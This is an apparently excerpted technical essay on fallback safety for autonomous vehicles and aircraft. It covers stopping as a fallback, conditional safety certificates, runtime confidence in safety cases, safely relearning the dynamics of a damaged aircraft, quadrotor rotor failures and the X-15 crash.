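A stop can support a sound fallback claim if there is evidence for four things, and that evidence does not come from the model that has just failed:

- The machine can reach rest in the space it has, with whatever braking or control remains.
- Rest is safer than moving in the place where it stops. For a car, this includes knowing whether anyone is underneath.
- It can stay there until help comes, without running out of energy or cooling and without blocking something urgent.
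- It does not leave that state until somebody or something has established that moving is safe.

Cruise's car failed the last condition because the software that let it move again after stopping relied on the faulty track. Waymo's cars failed the third condition, which a designer cannot check by considering one car alone. If 800 cars may stop at the same time, the claim holds only if there are enough staff to handle 800 requests or the cars can manage without them. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants federal rules to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

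Stopping usually requires less of a model than driving on or pulling over. Once a car has stopped on level ground, errors about its mass or the road's friction no longer affect where it goes, and it has no kinetic energy to hurt anyone. If stopping was a mistake, the car can still move later, whereas nobody can undo an injury caused by moving too soon. This is a good reason to make stopping the default for a slow vehicle on an ordinary street. That default would have prevented the dragging in 2023, and a wait of a few seconds would have given the remote staff time to intervene.

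The argument for waiting weakens the longer the car waits, because the harm to others grows and new information becomes less likely. A designer can therefore set a time limit, but what the car should do when it runs out depends on why it stopped. After a collision, the car should not move just because nobody has answered. At a dark traffic signal, it could treat the intersection as a four-way stop, as Waymo's cars did thousands of times that day, or pull out of the lane. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by CBS News, said that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection.

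## Safety certificates that are re-evaluated in operation

Whether stopping is a sound fallback depends on conditions that can change during a trip, such as the grip of the road or the number of staff free to answer a call. An ordinary safety certificate cannot account for these changes because an authority issues it before the machine goes into service. A conditional certificate stores a safety claim together with the conditions under which it holds, and an onboard program checks those conditions while the machine runs. If measurements show that the dynamics model is wrong, the program can determine which fallback claims still hold, provided the engineers listed every condition that depends on the model.

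### From safety case to conditional certificate

A safety case, like those that manufacturers of automated cars have to write, is an argument that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers split this main claim into smaller ones until a test, calculation or inspection can support each one directly. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), engineers have traditionally written safety cases by hand, often as a last step in development. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that if engineers have to update the argument after the system has gone into operation, it was invalid to begin with.

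John Rushby proposed moving part of certification into operation, according to *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015). Schneider and Trapp developed the idea into conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, in a 2013 article. A ConSert ranks several guarantees from best to worst and gives each one a Boolean function, a formula that is either true or false. These functions take two kinds of input, according to Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021, *WAP*). A demand is a safety property that another component has to guarantee, and runtime evidence is any check during operation with a yes-or-no result, such as whether the temperature is within a range. Experts still examine the whole safety argument beforehand, and the machine only evaluates the formulas.

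In the ConSert example, a baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself. Protection against this has to meet a stricter standard near housing, where bystanders are more common, than in remote fields. The ConSert therefore has three levels: full automation everywhere, full automation only in certain areas, and a default "that can always be granted", without automated steering or starting from standstill. The evaluation begins with the components that don't depend on others and works up to the baler.

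*Overture*, Fraunhofer IESE's guide to the method, explains how to derive a ConSert from a safety case. A claim that relies on another system becomes a demand, and evidence available only in operation becomes runtime evidence. The formula uses AND where the argument needs every sub-claim and OR where one of several is enough. In the guide's software, a condition with an unknown value counts as false.

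### A shuttle with three guarantees

Suppose a driverless shuttle has a scanner that sees 40 m ahead and takes half a second to start braking. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, it needs 35.5 m to stop from 20 m/s. From 8 m/s it needs 36.6 m even if the coefficient is only 0.1. Its certificate could look like this:

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Full speed: drive at up to 20 m/s | dry road AND brakes AND clear view |
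| Reduced speed: drive at up to 8 m/s | no wet ice AND brakes AND clear view |
| Stop within 40 m | brakes AND (dry road OR (no wet ice AND speed at most 8 m/s)) |

The condition "dry road" is true as long as the shuttle's deceleration matches the model with a friction coefficient of 0.8. "No wet ice" is true if an optical road sensor rules out coefficients below 0.1. "Brakes" is true if the brakes passed a test that morning, and "clear view" is true if the scanner finds nothing in the next 40 m.

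On leaving the depot, the shuttle brakes hard from 5 m/s and decelerates at 2.9 m/s², whereas the dry-road model implies 7.8 m/s². The "dry road" condition is now false, so the full-speed guarantee no longer holds. The other two guarantees each depend on a condition that is true and doesn't use the dry-road model, so the shuttle may continue at up to 8 m/s and can still stop within 40 m.

Suppose the engineers had written the condition for the stop simply as "brakes", because they had calculated that the shuttle stops within 35.5 m from its top speed and so considered the stop always available. That figure assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8, which the certificate doesn't record. The shuttle then gets the same reading on a slippery stretch of road at 20 m/s. "Dry road" turns false, but the certificate still lists a stop within 40 m, although the shuttle needs 78 m if the coefficient is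 0.3. The original certificate would have listed the stop as lost, because the shuttle is too fast for the second option. The reduced-speed guarantee doesn't help either, since slowing to 8 m/s takes 57 m of braking. The shuttle should brake under either certificate, but only under the original one would it have a reason to do more, such as warning the traffic ahead.

The worked example in Fraunhofer IESE's guide has a similar dependence. A robot arm picks parts out of boxes beside a person, and each speed setting requires that nobody can reach the arm before it stops. A laser scanner guarantees a minimum time before anyone can reach the arm. By the guide's formula, a scanning zone 2.5 m deep might guarantee about 0.7 seconds, after deductions for the scanner's response and the person's reach. Engineers calculate the arm's worst-case stopping time in advance from its speed, position, load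 and electrical delay. In operation, the arm's guarantee depends on the scanner's time and on a manual check that the speed settings are configured properly. If a load outside the engineers' assumptions lengthens the stop from 0.6 to 0.9 seconds, both conditions still hold, even though a person could now reach the arm before it stops. The guide suggests measuring the load so that a lightly loaded arm can move faster, and the same measurement could detect a load that is too heavy.

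*Planning to Stop* (2026) certifies a robot's planned motion up to a stop at its goal, with a braking manoeuvre in case the robot has to abort. The paper states that the guarantee carries over to the real robot only if the regions computed to enclose its motion are valid and the controller carries out the motion as certified. If the motion model proves wrong, the stop is therefore in doubt too.

### Which claims survive

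At the depot, the failed prediction of 7.8 m/s² assumed a dry road, working brakes, a correct accelerometer and a level road. Because of the Duhem problem, all four are now in doubt, so keeping the reduced-speed guarantee was premature. A stricter rule follows from the Boolean form of the certificate:

> A claim survives if at least one complete line of support for it avoids every premise now in doubt.

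A line of support is a set of conditions that together make the formula true. For the stop, one line is "brakes" and "dry road", and the other is "brakes", "no wet ice" and the speed limit. To apply the rule, the program sets every premise of the failed prediction to unknown, which counts as false, and evaluates the formulas again. This is safe because the formulas contain only ANDs and ORs, so changing an input from false to true can never make a true formula false. A guarantee that comes out true therefore remains true whichever of the doubtful premises are correct.

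Applied to the shuttle, the rule seems to invalidate all three formulas, including the one for stopping, because they all need "brakes" and the failed prediction assumed working brakes. The problem extends beyond the shuttle, since a machine's fallback usually relies on some of the same parts as its primary controller. Every prediction also assumes that the computer adds correctly and that its clock is right, and the fallback needs both.

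The reply is that a doubtful premise can have other evidence. The prediction relied on the morning's brake test. Suppose the shuttle also has sensors that measure the pressure in the brake lines, and that these show full pressure while the wheels are close to locking. As with the car approaching the lorry, this is evidence that the brakes work, whatever the result of the morning's test. The engineers can write this into the certificate:

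> brakes = morning's test OR (full pressure AND wheels close to locking)

The second line uses sensors that played no part in the failed prediction. The "Brakes" condition is true again, so the reduced-speed and stop guarantees hold again. There is usually plenty of evidence that the computer and its clock work, because other calculations that depend on them keep producing correct results. Such evidence must be recent, since the fault may be new, and it must be independent of whatever may be faulty. Hitomi's fault check kept passing for six hours because it used the faulty attitude estimate.

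Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) provides this kind of evidence for an aircraft that taxis using a neural network. Separate monitors estimate the aircraft's position from inertial sensors, GPS and conventional image processing. The program selects the monitor with the highest confidence and orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Assured Autonomy describes a demonstration in which the monitors intervened when the learned component had a simulated defect. If the neural network's estimate is refuted, GPS can still support a claim about the aircraft's position. But position monitors cannot support the claim that the aircraft will halt in time if the stored braking data are wrong.

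The rule may be too strict when only one premise has failed. Suppose GPS puts the aircraft 0.3 m from the centre line and the inertial sensors put it 1.2 m away, a difference larger than their stated errors allow. At least one reading is wrong, so the rule rejects both. But if exactly one is wrong, the aircraft is still within 2 m of the centre line. An engineer who is confident that faults occur one at a time can test the formula with each doubtful premise set to false in turn. That confidence needs its own evidence, because more than one probe was blocked at once on flight 447.

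If no independent evidence shows that the brakes work, the shuttle has no guaranteed stop. It should still brake, because braking is probably the best action available, but nobody knows where it will stop.

### Confidence as a number

A Boolean condition is either true or false, so it cannot represent a claim that is probably true. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) propose safety cases that engineers and software keep up to date throughout a system's life. Calculating confidence in the claims from operating data is central to the approach. A dynamic assurance case extends the approach to properties other than safety, such as reliability.

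Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, tested the idea on an aircraft taxiing without a pilot. A neural network used images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line, and a conventional controller steered. The safety-related claim was that the nose wheel stayed within 2 m of the centre line.

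Asaadi and colleagues built a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities change over time, to calculate confidence in this claim. It divides the aircraft's possible positions across the runway into nine intervals and gives each a probability, based on the current image, the neural network's estimates and the previous position. It also forecasts about two seconds ahead. If the probability of being more than 2 m off the line reaches 30%, the claim is no longer considered to hold. They chose this threshold by engineering judgement, to avoid both leaving the runway and stopping too often. The result is used to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

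The method was tested in a flight simulator, in light and weather conditions that neither the neural network nor the Bayesian network had been trained on. The table compares how often the taxiing system's own estimate and the Bayesian network correctly classified positions beyond the limit and positions within it.

| Neural network trained on | Test conditions | Violations recognised: taxiing system | Violations recognised: Bayesian network | Safe positions accepted: taxiing system | Safe positions accepted: Bayesian network |
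|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Clear weather only | Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear weather only | Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

Under an overcast sky, the neural network trained in clear weather missed almost every violation, while the Bayesian network caught almost all of them but raised some false alarms. In the last row, the Bayesian network still missed one violation in five. These encouraging results come only from simulated taxiing at constant speed, and Asaadi and colleagues say that useful data were hard to obtain. Both networks also use the same camera. The Bayesian network contains its own dynamics model, because it learned from simulations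 how the aircraft's position changes, and damage to the steering system would invalidate that model.

Another weakness of the threshold is that the claim can count as holding when the model has no useful information. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model of position changes to give every position the same probability when its inputs are unlike the data used to build it. Seven of the nine intervals lie within 2 m of the line, so the estimated probability of a violation is then only 2/9, or 22%, which is below the threshold. A separate minimum for the amount of relevant data would prevent the claim from counting as holding in such cases.

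Denney and Pai (2024) connect such measurements more closely to the safety case in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. They use the measurements to revise the risk assessment, and define when a set of safety indicators is consistent with the safety case.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, these are

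> belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Uncertainty starts at 1 and shrinks as data arrive, which distinguishes a claim with no data from one whose evidence is evenly divided. One example is a traffic cone detector that found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%. In operation, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a failure for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the nearby cones.

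Suppose three of ten frames fail. Adding them to the old counts would lower the belief only from 95.6% to 95.5%. Herd and colleagues therefore also move belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief from the latest ten frames, which is 25% here. In a simplified calculation, the belief drops to about 72%. It then recovers slowly as further frames pass.

Confidence should drop quickly in a fallback, but its recovery can be misleading. After the shuttle's dry-road model has been refuted, the shuttle may drive gently for an hour without another violation, because gentle braking doesn't test how much grip the road has. Confidence in the friction model should rise again only after measurements that would have exposed the fault. Herd and colleagues also assume that successive groups of frames are independent, an assumption they want to relax in future work. Their monitor counts missed cones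 by comparing the detector's output with the simulator's record of where the cones are, which a car on a real road doesn't have.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) presents a monitor that detects uncertain decisions by a drone's control program without access to its internal workings, and suggests using the result as evidence in a dynamic safety case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) combines evidence from development and operation for inspection robots. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which covers robots that work beside people, reports that practical applications remain scarce.

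Sometimes a certificate contains a number that no data support. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (2025) fills in a safety case for each drone mission from the manufacturer's specifications. For a drone that costs about $1,000, these include the highest permitted wind speed. The manual of a $50 drone gives no limit, only an instruction not to fly in wind at all, so the safety case uses a default of 3 m/s. The paper calls this default conservative, but even a light breeze of 3 m/s is more wind than the manual allows.

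### Unlisted assumptions and slow checks

The survival rule works only on premises that somebody has written down. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy decide what to monitor by asking what could challenge each claim in the safety argument during operation, and which measurements would reveal it. This method finds weaknesses in the argument as written, but it may miss a premise that the engineers took for granted and left out.

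Engineers can find some hidden dependencies by changing values in the design model. For the shuttle, they would lower the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.3 and recalculate every figure in the certificate. The stopping distance would rise from 35.5 m to 78 m, which reveals a dependence on friction even if the condition lists only "brakes". They can repeat this for the vehicle's mass, the braking force and the delay. The test cannot reveal a dependence on anything that the design model leaves out, such as the wrong signs in Hitomi's thruster table.

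Changes during the system's life create new dependencies. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes how one change to a safety case can have a "ripple effect" on requirements, evidence and other parts of the argument, and how engineers struggle to trace it through poorly structured documents. A ConSert makes the links between components explicit, but engineers still have to revise the formulas when a link changes.

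Evaluating the formulas takes little computation, but filtering the evidence takes time. The monitors in Fraunhofer IESE's guide take a majority vote over recent samples so that a single bad reading does not remove a guarantee. If the shuttle samples ten times a second and votes over the last three samples, an obstacle can go unreported for up to 0.2 seconds. At 20 m/s the shuttle covers 4 m in that time, almost all of the 4.5 m margin between its stopping distance and its scanner's range. If the scanner's result passes through a second component with its own vote, the delay can reach 0.4 seconds, and the shuttle no longer stops in time. The engineers therefore have to include the longest possible delay in the stopping distance, which lowers the permitted speed.

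Some updates to an assurance case need human involvement. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) connects the assurance case to the software operators use to monitor a remote machine. This might have helped Hitomi during the six hours before it entered safe mode, if someone had been monitoring it. Asaadi and colleagues recommend changing the written argument only between missions, since its main purpose is to convince people. During a mission, a machine can only choose among guarantees that engineers have already worked out, so they have to prepare the argument supporting a stop without the main dynamics model before the machine sets off.

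## Learning a new model safely after sudden damage

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and sudden damage may leave it in a condition that none of its engineers' guarantees cover. It then needs re-identification, which means learning a new dynamics model after measurements have invalidated the old one. Pilots have done this by hand. *Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly* (Ornik, Israel and Topcu, 2017) describes an aircraft that lost a wing in a collision with another plane. Its pilot used intuition and experience to keep enough control to land at a nearby airbase.

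A flight computer has to learn how the damaged aircraft responds by trying commands and measuring their effects. Larger commands reveal more, but they also move the aircraft further, by an amount nobody can predict yet.

### How large a probe is safe?

Suppose a damaged machine follows

> next state = x + bu + w

where x is a deviation that must stay between −1 and 1, u is the command, and w is a disturbance of at most 0.05. The damage has changed b, the effect of a command, and the engineers know only that it lies between 0.5 and 2. The state is now 0.6. A probe is a command that the controller issues in order to measure b. Dividing the observed change in x by u gives b with an error of at most 0.05/|u|, so a larger probe gives a better estimate.

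An outward probe pushes x towards the limit at 1. In the worst case, b is 2 and the disturbance pushes the same way, so u must satisfy 0.6 + 2u + 0.05 ≤ 1. An inward probe can use the whole range down to −1.

| Probe | Largest safe size | Error in b |
|---|---|---|
| Outward | 0.175 | ±0.29 |
| Inward | 0.775 | ±0.065 |
| Either direction, sign of b unknown | 0.175 | ±0.29 |

The inward probe is over four times as accurate, and it is what a cautious fallback would do anyway. This advantage disappears if the damage may have reversed the response (so that b could also lie between −2 and −0.5), because any probe might then turn out to be outward.

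A probe of 0.175 is still enough to find the sign, because it moves the state by at least 0.0875 and the disturbance can offset at most 0.05 of that. Once the controller knows the sign, it can use larger inward probes. It must probe soon, however, because the disturbance alone can carry the state from 0.6 to 0.75 in three steps, and from x = 0.75 onwards no single safe probe is certain to reveal the sign. A probe has to exceed 0.1 to be certain of revealing it, and a probe of 0.1 can move the state outward by up to 0.25.

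A probe must also leave the controller able to keep the state within the limits on later steps. An outward probe of 0.175 can leave the state at 1, where the next disturbance could break the machine. In this example, an inward command of 0.1 prevents that, because it cancels the largest disturbance even if b is only 0.5. On a plant whose deviations grow by themselves, the probe would have to end inside a set certified for every remaining value of b.

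### Learning from small test commands

Ornik and colleagues consider a system that has just changed abruptly and has only one run in which to learn. They assume that it follows

> ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u₁ + … + gₘ(x)uₘ

where the functions f and g₁ to gₘ are unknown. At any one state, the response is then a straight-line function of the commands, so m + 1 suitable tests determine the response to every possible command. The algorithm keeps the command it is already using, then changes one of its m components at a time by a small amount δ, holding each version for a short time ε. Ornik and colleagues call these changes "wiggles".

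Suppose a damaged drone sinks at 2 m/s when its single command is 0 and at 1.5 m/s when the command is 0.1. A straight line through these two measurements predicts that the drone will climb at 3 m/s when the command is 1. But an error of 0.1 m/s in the second measurement would change this prediction by 1 m/s. Testing a smaller change in the command would disturb the flight less, but the same measurement error would then change the prediction more.

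The program then chooses the command that scores best on a goodness function, which the designer writes. For an aircraft near the ground, this function could measure how fast the aircraft moves away from the ground. After a short time the program tests the response again, because the aircraft has reached a new state where f and g may differ.

Ornik and colleagues prove that, after the first cycle, the score of the command in use stays within a calculable margin of the best available score. The proof needs upper limits on f and g and on how fast they change from one state to another. The designer can make the margin as small as desired by choosing a small δ and a much smaller ε. The researchers describe this bound as very rough. In a second example, a controlled oscillator, the scores of the best and worst commands never differ by more than about 5.5, but to guarantee a margin of 1 by the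 formula, each test could last only about a tenth of a trillionth of a second.

The theorem concerns only the direction of travel at each moment, which is why Ornik and colleagues call the method myopic. It does not prove that the aircraft will avoid the ground. In the first seconds of Air France flight 447's emergency, a goodness function that rewarded climbing would have favoured the nose-up climb that led to the stall.

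The test case for the method was a simulated Boeing 747 in its landing configuration, with extra nonlinear terms to imitate damage to the horizontal stabiliser. The aircraft started in level flight at 100 feet. The controller's first priority was to keep the aircraft above the ground, its second to keep the pitch within 23° of level and the climb rate within 30 feet per second, and its third to settle the aircraft between 900 and 1,100 feet. It tested the two controls, elevator and thrust, for a tenth of a millisecond in every tenth of a second.

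The simulated aircraft reached about 1,000 feet after 75 seconds and settled within the target range 75 seconds later. It briefly exceeded its pitch and climb-rate limits on the way up. The theorem did not apply to this run, because the goodness function jumped from one priority to the next.

The run also depended on perfect measurements of the full state. When a change in altitude is measured over 0.1 milliseconds, a 1 mm error in that change produces a 10 m/s error in the climb rate. A real actuator might need 0.1 seconds for each test, so three tests would take 0.3 seconds. Ornik and colleagues also based the goodness function on the fact that elevator and thrust act first on pitch rate and vertical speed, but some kinds of damage could change this.

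### Places the aircraft can certainly reach

A pilot with a damaged aircraft also has to choose an airport that it can still reach. *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Ornik, 2019) calculates a set of states that the aircraft can reach under any dynamics consistent with two pieces of knowledge. The first is the aircraft's response at its current state, which can be found by wiggling the controls. The second is a pair of bounds, L_f and L_G, on how fast the drift f and the control effect G can change as the state changes.

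At the current state the aircraft can move with the drift f(0), plus a velocity of its own choosing in any direction up to some size r. At a distance s, the drift may have changed by L_f s and the control effect may have weakened by L_G s. The aircraft can therefore still count on the velocity f(0) plus any velocity no larger than

> r − (L_f + L_G)s

This shrinks to zero at s = r/(L_f + L_G), and beyond that distance the measurement at the starting point no longer guarantees any velocity. Within that distance, a program can calculate which states the system can reach using only the guaranteed velocities. Every state it finds is reachable under every model that fits the data.

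In a one-dimensional example, r is 0.5, L_f is 0.1 and L_G is 0.7. Ornik derives formulas for the guaranteed and the true reach, which give these distances:

| Time | Guaranteed, either side | True, left | True, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 4.19 |

The guarantee is nearly exact at first but becomes very conservative later. Ornik shows that this is partly unavoidable, because in this example no method with the same knowledge could guarantee more.

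His second example is a simple model of an aircraft whose controls are failing in a wind. Their effect falls from 1 to zero over ten units of time, but the program allows for a loss twice as fast and for changes in the wind. After 3.3 units it can no longer guarantee any control. By then the guaranteed region is a disc with a radius of 1.7. The aircraft could actually have covered a disc with a radius of 2.8 by that time, and one with a radius of 5 by the time its controls failed completely. The pilot would therefore reject some airports that were within reach, which is safer than accepting one that was not.

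The theorem assumes full actuation, meaning that the commands can push the state in every direction independently. Real aircraft do not meet this assumption because the pilot cannot command position directly, and Ornik calls his aircraft model rudimentary. The method extends to systems with fewer commands, but it then guarantees motion only in the directions those commands control. The calculation also does not include obstacles.

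The two rate limits are the more serious assumption. According to *Reachability of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2021), they come from knowledge of the system's design and physical laws. But the design describes the undamaged aircraft, and a torn wing may stall abruptly at a speed where an intact one would not. A limit that follows from physics alone, such as the greatest force the air can exert at a given speed, better supports a sound fallback claim.

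### Experiments that are safe under every remaining model

Neither of Ornik's methods proves that the learning itself is safe. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) requires this. The method begins with a set of models that contains the true one. In each experiment, the experimenter starts the system in a chosen state and observes it for T steps. A starting state is allowed only if the system would stay within its limits for all T steps under every model in the set. The result rules out some models, so more starting states become safe. By contrast, the quadrotor's certified set shrinks when its disturbance bound has to grow.

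One of their examples has two state variables, p and q, which must both stay between 1 and 3. They follow

> next p = k₁p + k₂q
>
> next q = k₃p + k₄q

where k₁ and k₄ are between 1 and 2, and k₂ and k₃ are between 0 and 1. At first only the starting state (1, 1) is safe, because from any other state the largest coefficients would carry p or q above 3. The experiment leads to (1, 2). So k₁ + k₂ = 1, which is possible only if k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0, and k₃ + k₄ = 2.

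The state (2, 1) is now safe too, because the next p will be 2 and the next q will be 2 + k₃, which is at most 3. Starting there leads to (2, 3), so k₃ and k₄ are both 1 and the experimenter knows the whole model. An experimenter who had to choose all the experiments in advance could only have repeated the first one and would never have learned the rest of the model.

For linear systems with n state variables and exact measurements, Ahmadi and colleagues prove the following:

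| How long each experiment must stay safe | Experiments needed |
|---|---|
| One step | At most n, or a proof that safe learning is impossible |
| Two steps | n/2, rounded up, for almost every system |
| Forever | One, for almost every system |

In the last two rows, the safe starting states must also fill some volume at the outset, so that a small error in placing the system does no harm. Experiments that must stay safe forever therefore require the assumption that every model in the set is stable, meaning that deviations die out by themselves. If deviations grew under even one model, the safe starting states could not fill any volume. Computing the exact set of safe starting states is too hard even for a single known model, so the program used in these rows finds a smaller set that is certainly safe.

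In simulations of 100 random systems, each with four variables and 16 unknown coefficients, the program learned every system safely in four experiments. Each starting state also had a score, where lower is better. Using earlier results to choose each experiment reduced the average total score from −0.77 to −1.22. No method could have averaged less than −3.18.

A damaged aircraft cannot restart its flight from a different attitude, the way an engineer can return a robot arm to a chosen position between experiments. The main results also concern systems that run without commands or under a fixed controller, although Ahmadi and colleagues extend the one-step case to commands. Most importantly, the initial set must contain the damaged system. Measurements have just refuted the old set, so someone must have prepared a wider one in advance, as in the probing example, where the range from 0.5 to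 2 was available from the start.

### Quadrotors that lost rotors

A quadrotor uses its four rotors to control its total thrust, roll, pitch and yaw (rotation about its vertical axis). If it loses one rotor, it can no longer control all four of these. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) describes a solution from earlier work, which is to give up control of yaw and keep control of the rest. In 2014, Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea worked out how a quadrotor can hold its position after losing one, two opposite or three propellers. The vehicle spins continuously and tilts its axis of rotation to move sideways. They flew it without one propeller and without two, and simulated the loss of three.

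When one rotor of a quadrotor fails, the opposite one has to slow almost to a stop, or the vehicle tips over. The other two then carry the weight. Both turn in the same direction, so the body spins faster and faster the opposite way until air resistance balances their torque. Each of the two must also produce about twice its usual thrust, which on a 0.5 kg quadrotor means going from 1.2 N to about 2.5 N. All four rotors together must therefore be able to produce thrust of about twice the vehicle's weight. If a heavy payload reduces this to one and a half times the weight, the two remaining rotors cannot keep the vehicle up, whatever the controller learns.

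*Incremental Nonlinear Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadrotor with Complete Loss of Two Opposing Rotors* goes further: the 2020 paper reports wind-tunnel flights at more than 8 m/s. Its method needs less of a model than most. The controller measures the current acceleration and changes the command by the missing acceleration divided by b̂, its estimate of a command's effect. If the true effect is b and there is no delay, each update multiplies the remaining error by

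> 1 − b/b̂

If the estimate b̂ is twice the true value b, the error halves at each update. If b is more than twice b̂, or has the opposite sign, the error grows. The measured acceleration already includes the effects of gusts and drag, so the controller needs no model of them, but it does need a rough estimate of b.

*Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) deals with the loss of one, two or three rotors. The controller is "passive" in that it does not first have to find out which rotor has failed. This saves time and avoids a wrong diagnosis.

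These flights show that a small aircraft can survive severe damage. They are weaker evidence for re-identification, because the engineers knew the fault would be a lost rotor and designed for it. This approach is closer to switching among prepared models than to learning an unknown one.

### The X-15 crash

The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959, was one of the earliest aircraft with an adaptive controller, which adjusts its own settings in flight. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the third X-15 was the only one with this system. On 15 November 1967, that aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only flight accident to kill a crew member on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

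NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the trouble to an electrical anomaly in an experiment aboard the aircraft, so the adaptive system did not start it. A NASA presentation adds that managers had not required environmental tests of such equipment, and that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted the pilot to possible control problems and false data.

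The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017) describes how the X-15's adaptive system set off a pitching oscillation as the aircraft fell into thicker air. The oscillation grew until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart.

The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, raised its gain (how strongly it reacted to a deviation) as far as it could without causing an oscillation. A high gain is appropriate in thin air, where the control surfaces have little effect. But air at 35 km is about a hundred times as dense as at 70 km, where control was lost, so at the same speed a movement of the control surfaces has about a hundred times the effect. Unless the controller reduced its gain fast enough, b in the quadrotor formula would be far more than twice b̂, so a setting learned from good data can become dangerous within seconds.

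In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident's circumstances with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96, then presented an adaptive controller with a proof of correctness. Such proofs still depend on assumptions about the aircraft, and many in adaptive control assume that the sign of a command's effect is known. Work on adaptive control has continued, and NASA reports that an adaptive system for its Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

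Learned controllers can adapt without deliberate probes. The drone in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* predicts disturbance bounds from its recent flight history, which could save time after damage. But the prediction is reliable only if the damage resembles something in the training data. Losing part of a wing is also likely to be the kind of abrupt change that *Who Improves the Robot?* excludes from its guarantee.

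If a learned controller survives 300 failures drawn at random from a simulator, an engineer can be 95% confident that it would survive at least 99% of the failures that the simulator generates. This does not prove that the controller would survive a failure on any particular flight, and it does not cover damage that the simulator leaves out.

### When to resume normal operation

Under the EU's rules, a driverless vehicle may drive on once the cause of its stop has gone. An aircraft that has lost part of a wing stays damaged for the rest of the flight, so it needs a criterion for leaving fallback control that is based on its new model.

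The system first needs new bounds on b that are tight enough for the primary controller. Suppose that controller uses u = −1.5x on the machine from the probing example, which keeps x within the limits for any b up to 1.3. If the true value of b is 1.1 and the disturbance is zero during the probe, an outward probe of 0.175 gives a range of 0.81 to 1.39, which is too wide because it extends past 1.3. The inward probe gives a range of 1.04 to 1.16, so the primary controller would be safe to use.

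The controller should then test these bounds on data that it did not use to calculate them, with a command large enough to expose an error. Under the new bounds, x should rise by 0.47 to 0.63 for a command of 0.5. If b had meanwhile fallen to 0.8, the rise would be at most 0.45, and the test would fail. A command of 0.01 would usually pass even if b were 2, because the disturbance would hide the difference.

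A passed test also becomes less reliable over time if the damage can get worse. If b can change by 0.01 per step, its upper bound rises from 1.16 to 1.3 after 14 steps. By then the controller must take another measurement or return to the fallback.

Finally, the current state must lie in the primary controller's certified set, recalculated for the new bounds. For the quadrotor that was descending too fast for its wider disturbance bound, confirming that bound would not restore the certificate. The fallback would first have to slow the quadrotor down, and without enough room to do so, the quadrotor could hit the ground even with an accurate estimate of the disturbance.
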